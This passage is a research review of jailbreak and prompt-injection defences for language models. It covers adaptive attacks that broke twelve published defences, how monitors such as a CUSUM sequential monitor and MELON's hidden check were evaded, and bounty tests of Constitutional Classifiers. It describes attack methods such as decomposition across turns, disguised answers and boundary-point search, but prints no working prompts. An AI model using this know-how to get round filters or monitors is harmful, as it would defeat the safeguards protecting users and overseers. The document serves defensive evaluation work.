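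The clearest result is for the perplexity detector, which flagged none of the 3,000 records and so missed all 346 successful jailbreaks among them. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records, which may explain part of the lower ASR on Phi-4. If the auditors used one reference model throughout, a prompt's perplexity did not depend on which of the six models was under attack, so the effective sample is 100 prompts. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 4%. The auditors also used thresholds of 2 to 10 with windows of ten tokens, whereas Alon and Kamfonas found a threshold of about 1,000 best. Despite these different settings, Alon and Kamfonas's classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

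### A monitor that reads the whole conversation

An attacker can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and ask them one at a time. Sequential Monitors, the sixth defence, is designed for this decomposition attack. After each turn, it checks the whole conversation so far and decides whether to end it. Because it checks only one conversation, it would not detect an attacker who spread the questions over several.

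The published framework leaves open how evidence should build up from turn to turn. The auditors supplied a standard statistical rule called CUSUM. A scorer gives each turn a number ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn looks more like an attack than like ordinary use and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor keeps a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. With scores of 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the total goes from 0.2 to 0, then 0.1, then 0.5. If h were 3, the monitor would stay silent.

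CUSUM has a proven advantage in detecting a change quickly, but only if the scores average below zero before the attack and above zero once it begins. Polite, harmless-looking questions may never push the average above zero. The proof is also about long sequences, and these conversations had four turns.

Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those jailbreaks (87.9%). If every alarm had stopped the conversation in time, 37% of all conversations would still have ended in a jailbreak.

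The auditors also report a false positive rate (FPR) of 15.1%, because the monitor flagged 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. However, they describe the 6,000 conversations as decomposition attacks, so many of those 523 alarms may have correctly identified an attack that the model then refused. The figure does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt an honest user.

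It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the published monitor. The auditors cite a 93% success rate for it on its own benchmark, where they say the individual questions looked more suspicious. They used different conversations and chose the stopping rule themselves. A keyword scorer produced half of their records and a language model produced the other half, but they did not report the two separately. The keyword scorer would probably miss politely worded questions, so it could account for much of the monitor's failure to raise an alarm. The auditors call separate results the most important next measurement for this defence.

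The models' own training helped less in these conversations than on single prompts, and a model's record on single prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour over several turns. DeepSeek-r1 had refused all the single prompts when undefended, but the attack succeeded in 75.7% of its conversations. The rate was 34.9% for Qwen, 21% for Gemma and 5% for OLMo. The auditors did not report results for the same conversations without a monitor, so the monitor's effect cannot be measured from these figures.

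### Failure without adaptation

No attacker in the audit studied a defence or learned from its responses. The attacks got through because their writers used ordinary language, while several of the defences relied on features peculiar to machine-generated strings. Readers of an evaluation need to know more than that the attacker was defence-unaware, because GCG strings and public role-plays both fit that description and can give very different results.

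Adapting an attack to the defence does not necessarily reveal this weakness. Robey and colleagues built a version of GCG aimed at SmoothLLM, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. This attack still depended on an optimised string, so it could not show how SmoothLLM would handle a jailbreak written as a story. Evaluators need to vary the kind of attack as well as how much the attacker knows about the defence.

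The audit is too small to show how often real attacks fall outside each defence's conditions. One hundred prompts cannot represent everything people try, and the auditors did not weight them by frequency of use. But an operator can check the conditions with little effort before relying on a defence. For a perplexity filter, the operator can score a few hundred current public jailbreaks and a similar number of ordinary requests, then see whether any threshold separates the two groups.

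## Twelve defences retested with adaptive attacks

The audit changed the kind of prompt, but its attackers still did not know the defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that could adjust to each one. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12. Some of the team had previously seen published defences for image classifiers fail in much the same way.

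### The precedent in image classification

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier mislabels it. An attacker with access to the classifier can find one by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they worked even if the attacker knew everything about the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by changing the image at random. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients, averaged over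 the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Adversarial training held up better. During training, a program repeatedly generates new attacks against the current version of the classifier, and the classifier trains on them. Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against this defence, but they did not disprove its designers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. One is that an attacker with full access does worse than one without it, although extra access cannot hurt an attacker. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. Either result suggests a faulty attack rather than a strong defence.

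Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive test, and broke every one. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out what would beat their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

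No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A reader therefore learns little from the word "adaptive" alone, which can describe anything from rerunning somebody else's attack to spending weeks on one defence.

### Why text is harder to attack by program

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers could define the problem exactly. The attacker wanted a wrong label and could change each pixel by no more than, say, 8 parts in 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models can't be defined this precisely, because a jailbreaker can send any text and whether the answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Text is also made of discrete tokens, which makes gradients a poor guide for finding attacks.

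Judging the results is harder too. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the evaluator's own judge model as its output filter and get a perfect score by definition, however many harmful answers the judge overlooked. Companies also update their models without notice, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers either demonstrate a clear real-world harm or study a small, exactly defined problem, as the "purple" experiment did. They also record an opposing view, that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context.

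In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues compared human and automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Up to three experienced red-teamers worked separately on each harmful request, with 30 minutes each and an ordinary chat window. One of the four defences they attacked was Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt the internal processing that leads to harmful answers. The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 requests, and their successes took 13.9 minutes on average. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, counting every request on which at least one of them worked. Against the other three defences, the red-teamers succeeded on between 70% and 88% of requests.

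The red-teamers could hold a conversation, while each program had to succeed in one message. The difference therefore reflects both human skill and the advantage of several turns, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two figures. A chatbot operator would still learn more from the 51.7% figure.

### How the attacks adapted

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how the defended system responds, selects the most promising candidates, and updates how it makes new ones. They used four versions of this loop, built from existing ideas to show that breaking the defences required nothing new.

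The gradient version uses the target model's internals, as GCG does. The researchers consider such methods unreliable for text and ran this one against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the attacks and is trained towards whatever scored well. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The researchers also gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, so it had information about the defence as well as feedback on its attacks.

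The search version also uses a language model to write attacks, but leaves that model unchanged and shows it earlier attempts with their scores. It was limited to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers ran a public contest for the human version.

The researchers chose the version of the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They checked successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can find ways to raise its score without achieving its aim. In one case, the attacker learned that repetitive text scored well, but those scores were not useful for evaluating the defence.

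### What happened to the twelve defences

Most of the tests used prompt injection instead of jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other material that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. The instructions are meant to turn the agent against its user.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work using tools such as email and calendars. They used 80 of its scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. They tested the two jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

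Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text automatically optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check.

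| Defence | Threat tested | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| RPO | Jailbreak | – | 96% and 98% | Gradient and reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
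| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% | Search |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% | Search |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | – | Over 80% | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Prompt injection | 23% | 76% or 95% | Search |

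The figures for the four filters were measured on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an ASR. The model did this task instead of the user's, and its accuracy was about as high as without the defence.

The study also reports the AgentDojo results by model, and these are less uniform. The next table gives the ASR in per cent, first for AgentDojo's standard attack template and then for the search. The MetaSecAlign column is for a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained with that defence.

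| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |

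Spotlighting's 1% ASR was measured on MetaSecAlign, which had an ASR of only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static ASR was 30% with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting did little even against static attacks. Some misleading results in this field may therefore come from omitting a comparison with the undefended model, as well as from using static attacks.

Such a comparison would not help with GPT-5 Mini, because the template failed every time, with or without a defence. The static test therefore gave no information about any of the defences. The search succeeded on between 47% and 75% of scenarios in the table.

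Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences did not make models more robust. Their results support this for three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of the 80 scenarios is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but the search varies a great deal from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on this model. PIGuard gave more consistent protection, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's usefulness score on AgentDojo's tasks from 74% to 39%.

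### What secrecy was worth to MELON

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to prepare for it.

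Nasr and colleagues first ran the search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without telling the attacker how the defence worked. The ASR was 76%. The attacker had found by trial and error injections that happened to take effect only in the first run. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. It quickly worked out how to make the two runs differ, and the ASR rose to 95%.

This is the closest the study comes to measuring what a defender gains when the attacker doesn't know the defence. The search succeeded every time on the same model with no defence. MELON stopped 24% of attacks while it was secret and 5% once the attacker knew about it, so secrecy accounted for 19 percentage points, or about four-fifths, of its protection. In the scenarios where the informed attacker succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries, compared with 14 when there was no defence.

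The result also allows a rough comparison of knowledge of the defence with feedback. AgentDojo's static template, which used neither, succeeded against MELON 23% of the time on this model. Feedback and repeated attempts raised the ASR to 76%, and knowledge of the defence raised it to 95%. An evaluator who withholds the description of a defence but allows hundreds of attempts therefore removes the smaller of the two advantages.

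These figures come from one defence on one model. With 80 scenarios, the margin of error on the 19 points is about ten points either way, not counting variation between runs of the search. The 53-point rise combines the effects of feedback and extra attempts, because the template had only one attempt. Nobody tested the remaining combination, an attacker who knows how MELON works but gets only one attempt. That test would take little compute and would show how much knowing the defence helps an attacker who cannot practise.

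### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each combining an AgentDojo scenario with a model and, in some cases, a defence. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell contestants that a defence might be present. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, then revise their text and try again.

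At least one contestant beat each challenge. The contestants as a group succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, and the search succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison is between the best result from a crowd and a single run of the search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and think the program would have done much better with several independent runs. The contest is good evidence that the scenarios were breakable, but weaker evidence that a skilled person is better than the program.

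The share of individual submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that removes suspicious text is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge or how much practice they had. The same caution applies to results that look good for a defence. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON may have made the contestants work much harder, but they still broke it.

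Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of any defence in use. Participants in their own contest did not get these details, so the results probably understate what informed people could have done.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Ten of the 12 results concern prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) call prompt injection and jailbreaks fundamentally different problems, although some methods of attack and defence overlap. Someone injecting a prompt has to divert an agent from its user's task, whereas a jailbreaker controls the whole request. An evaluator can check for a successful injection by looking at what the agent did, but has to judge the answer to a jailbreak.

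Against jailbreaks, the study tested only RPO, which adds text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Both failed almost completely, and the human red-teamers had already beaten Circuit Breakers on half of their requests a year earlier. Nasr and colleagues did not test any filter against jailbreaks, so their results don't show how well a classifier would work if it screened both requests and answers for dangerous content.

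A critic could also object that real attackers have less computing power than the attackers in these tests. Nasr and colleagues wanted to test the defences rather than the attacker's computing power. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but say that a defence is not comparably difficult to break if a cluster of processors can do it in 24 hours.

The objection matters little for the search attacks. In the scenarios where they succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The reinforcement-learning attacks needed 160 attempts per test case, as well as training for the attacker. These attacks beat both jailbreak defences, so the resources an attacker needs are a more open question for jailbreaks than for prompt injection.

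Even a hundred queries may be too many for some attackers. Luo and Han note that repeated suspicious queries cost money and could lead to detection. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort in computation, and suggests that future work compare that effort with the attacker's potential gain. Its experiments used GCG, PAIR and one other family of attacks without adapting them to any defence, so its estimates of the effort could be too high for an attacker who does adapt.

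Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at several attempt budgets can reveal differences between tasks that a single ASR hides. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, which an operator would want to know.

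The search attacks on the filters used information that most real attackers lack, namely the filter's confidence score after each attempt and whether it had raised an alarm. This is realistic for a filter that anyone can download, such as Protect AI's, because an attacker can run a copy and read the scores. It is less realistic for Model Armor, which is Google's own product. However, the contestants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters without having the scores.

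The 12 results are not a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. The 100% for StruQ means that the model printed a phrase the attacker chose, while the 100% for Circuit Breakers means that the model gave harmful answers. The researchers say they aimed only to show that current evaluations mislead, not to compare defences.

The team also left out "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In these systems, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material, so the material cannot add new actions to the plan. The team objects that such systems suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection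 of the type it covers. Some operators would accept this seven-point drop. The "twelve of twelve" result therefore applies only to the defences the team chose to attack, not to all defences.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Some researchers now state which attacker they assume. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents that browse the web against two attackers. One does not know the defence and always uses the same pop-up, while the other gets feedback and refines the attack separately for each defence. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against static attacks.

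The RAISED team tried an adaptive attack, but in most configurations it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. Instead of reporting an ASR of zero, they left the result out of their claims and wrote that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of adaptive robustness. The image-classification work led to the same conclusion, which applies to any automated attacker that learns only from its successes.

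Later comparisons have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average ASR across existing defences rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. One likely reason is that the static test was tougher, since it used the most successful of several static attacks for each defence, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a single template for their AgentDojo comparison. The attackers and models also differ, so the smaller gap does not show that defences have improved.

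*MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who knows its full algorithm and settings. The paper reports that the filter was the only usable defence among those compared. The same team designed the defence and the attack, as in many of the tests that Tramèr and colleagues found inadequate, so the claim needs an independent check. The paper also tested MELON, which kept the ASR low on question-answering tasks, but mostly by discarding the documents that contained the answers. MELON's accuracy fell to 9.8% on one set of questions and 0.86% on another, so reporting only the ASR would have made it look successful.

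Two of the defences that held up in 2026 use ordinary program code instead of a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an attacker driven by a language model, which revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a chatbot. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but an output filter written in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

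The other is Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against a set of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. Progent cut the success rate of the benchmark's static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to target Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

The 2.6% alone is not reassuring. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the static attacks, so the best available ASR is at least 4.2%. The adaptive attack did worse than that, so it failed to adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to get round than detectors, and they leave stronger attacks to future work.

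Neither success is easy to repeat against jailbreaks, because program code can check for a known secret or a forbidden action, but not for harmful content in general.

Models themselves have also become harder to attack. Since late 2025, the security company Gray Swan has held six rounds of a public prompt-injection contest, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from this contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were transferred attacks that contestants had developed earlier, so the test had become static.

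Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger adaptive attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and have 320 queries between them. They tested it in 100 new scenarios, in which it tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. They also switched off the protections that Google places around its models. The results therefore show how readily a model follows a stranger's instructions, not how often it would do something dangerous.

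Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, did best. It resisted attacks run by another copy of Argon in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1% of scenarios.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack with any of three earlier Gemini models, Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios at 150 queries. A laboratory with only these earlier models would have run a properly adaptive test, with the same scenarios and number of queries, and reported a perfect score. Feedback also mattered, as one of these weaker attackers reduced the figure to 92% once it could read Argon's private reasoning.

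## Constitutional Classifiers: outsiders attack a defence they partly know

Anyone who tries to jailbreak a major commercial chatbot today probably knows that filters guard it. Such an attacker can see which requests the chatbot refuses, but not the filters' weights or training data. They know more than the defence-unaware attacker in the AlcaTRAz test and less than the attacker who had MELON's paper and code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid outsiders to attack its main jailbreak defence under roughly these conditions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence and the earliest of these tests.

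### Training filters from written rules

The system uses two filters, an input classifier and an output classifier. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filters should block and allow. For example, the rules for chemical weapons block advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

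The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token t for which

p(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ) > τ,

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more honest users. Stopping partway could also be too late, but Sharma and colleagues found that harmful information got out before the cut-off in only about 1.2% of 10,000 attempts.

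### The bug bounty

The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that worked on only one of them would be of little help.

Anthropic ran the test through HackerOne as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours". Participants received a description of the system's architecture and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could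 learn which of their answers had passed and try once more.

To count as universal, a single jailbreak had to obtain answers to all ten questions. Each answer needed at least half the score that an unrestricted model earned on a checklist of harmful details. None of the 113 reports met this standard. Nine contained answers to more than six questions, but no report contained more than five answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's. One report had seemed to succeed until the researchers found a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

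Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The nine partial successes support his objection. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist. The nine reports therefore probably overstate how much useful help the participants obtained, though they may have obtained some.

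The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The result therefore shows only that a filter too strict to sell can resist skilled outsiders for two months.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed participants whether each of the model's answers was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, gives the results.

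Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Counting everyone who tried, 13,960 users spent over 10,000 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that drew detailed, harmful answers to all eight questions. It called a second participant's jailbreak borderline because they had to feed in parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

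The universal jailbreak came from the public challenge, though a later summary by Anthropic attributes it to a "bug bounty program".

If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed it. A bounty that finds nothing shows only that the time and skill people spent on it were not enough, and slightly more might have been. The bounty's clean result also doesn't show that its system was stronger than the one in the challenge. If people found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test would find none about 28% of the time. One success is too few to estimate that rate well, but the difference between finding none in the bounty and one in the challenge is smaller than it seems.

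### What the filters cost honest users

Sharma and colleagues trained a second version of the defence with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

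The two best-known results therefore come from different systems. The version that withstood the bounty refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few extra refusals was tested only on fixed prompts in the paper. Some of those prompts were designed to get round classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to this version. The public challenge may have used a system closer to the second version, since both concerned chemical weapons, but Anthropic's post doesn't give that system's refusal rate.

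### The successor system

Anthropic kept testing its original design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or they could have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier, which never saw the question, did not recognise the disguised answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question.

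This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on the suspicious ones. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

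The researchers ran a paid red-teaming programme for each version, with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight in half the detail an unrestricted model would give. This criterion partly addresses Willison's objection.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals of real traffic |
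|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system needs roughly 1% of the computation used to run the model. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the team's later build of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

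The evidence on robustness is weaker than the last row suggests. In about 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the final system had been as weak as the original design, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the payments and half of the questions between programmes. The final system may well be stronger, but one bounty of this size cannot establish that.

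Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Later tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has a red team that works with the large AI companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the team describes finding attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, reporting them to Anthropic and helping to fix them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a UK AISI post about an automated attack, reports that the team has jailbroken every model it has tested.

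The only feedback that attack needs is whether the system flagged each request. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), developing a working attack took 660,000 queries and $330 for Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 for the input classifier that guarded OpenAI's GPT-5. Both attacks also worked on a wide range of questions that were not used to develop them.

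Anthropic did better in a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 chosen by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. None of the attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 448 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

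Timm and colleagues used only static attacks and deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target, such as the boundary-point attack, so the July result does not show whether Anthropic has stopped that attack. They also tested only 1,000 random combinations of the more than 100 million the techniques allow. Zero successes in 1,000 draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard and say that passing it does not guarantee security. It does separate models that stop common attacks from models that don't, such as Grok, for which each universal jailbreak cost the attacker only $58.

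### Which of the attacker's costs should count

An operator can object that tests like the public challenge are too easy for attackers. Anthropic points out that a real attacker has no grader and could check a dangerous answer only by trying to follow it. The company could also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers during an attack, which it did not do in the challenge. Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks cut Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. If a defence creates these difficulties for real attackers, a test that removes them underestimates its value.

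The argument about feedback is partly right. Attackers, especially novices, get little feedback on the quality of an answer, and an expert who could judge the answer needs the answer less. But every user learns whether the system blocked a request, and the boundary-point attack needed only that information.

Account bans can be expensive for an attacker who has to search. If a search takes Q queries, the system flags a fraction f of them, and the operator closes an account after b flags, the attacker needs about

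Qf / b

accounts. With 660,000 queries, half of them flagged, and a limit of 100 flags, that is 3,300 accounts, which would be a much bigger obstacle than the $330. It isn't an impossible one, given the bulk registration of accounts that Google Threat Intelligence Group has reported. The cost also falls only on whoever does the searching, not on people who copy the finished jailbreak.

The value of bans also depends on how well the operator detects misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) describes a monitor, running since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier,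 so it does not account for attacks that both missed. The monitor flags conversations for later investigation and does not block them, so the attacker may already have the answer. Anthropic has also announced automated misuse monitoring for business customers whose data it does not keep (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026).

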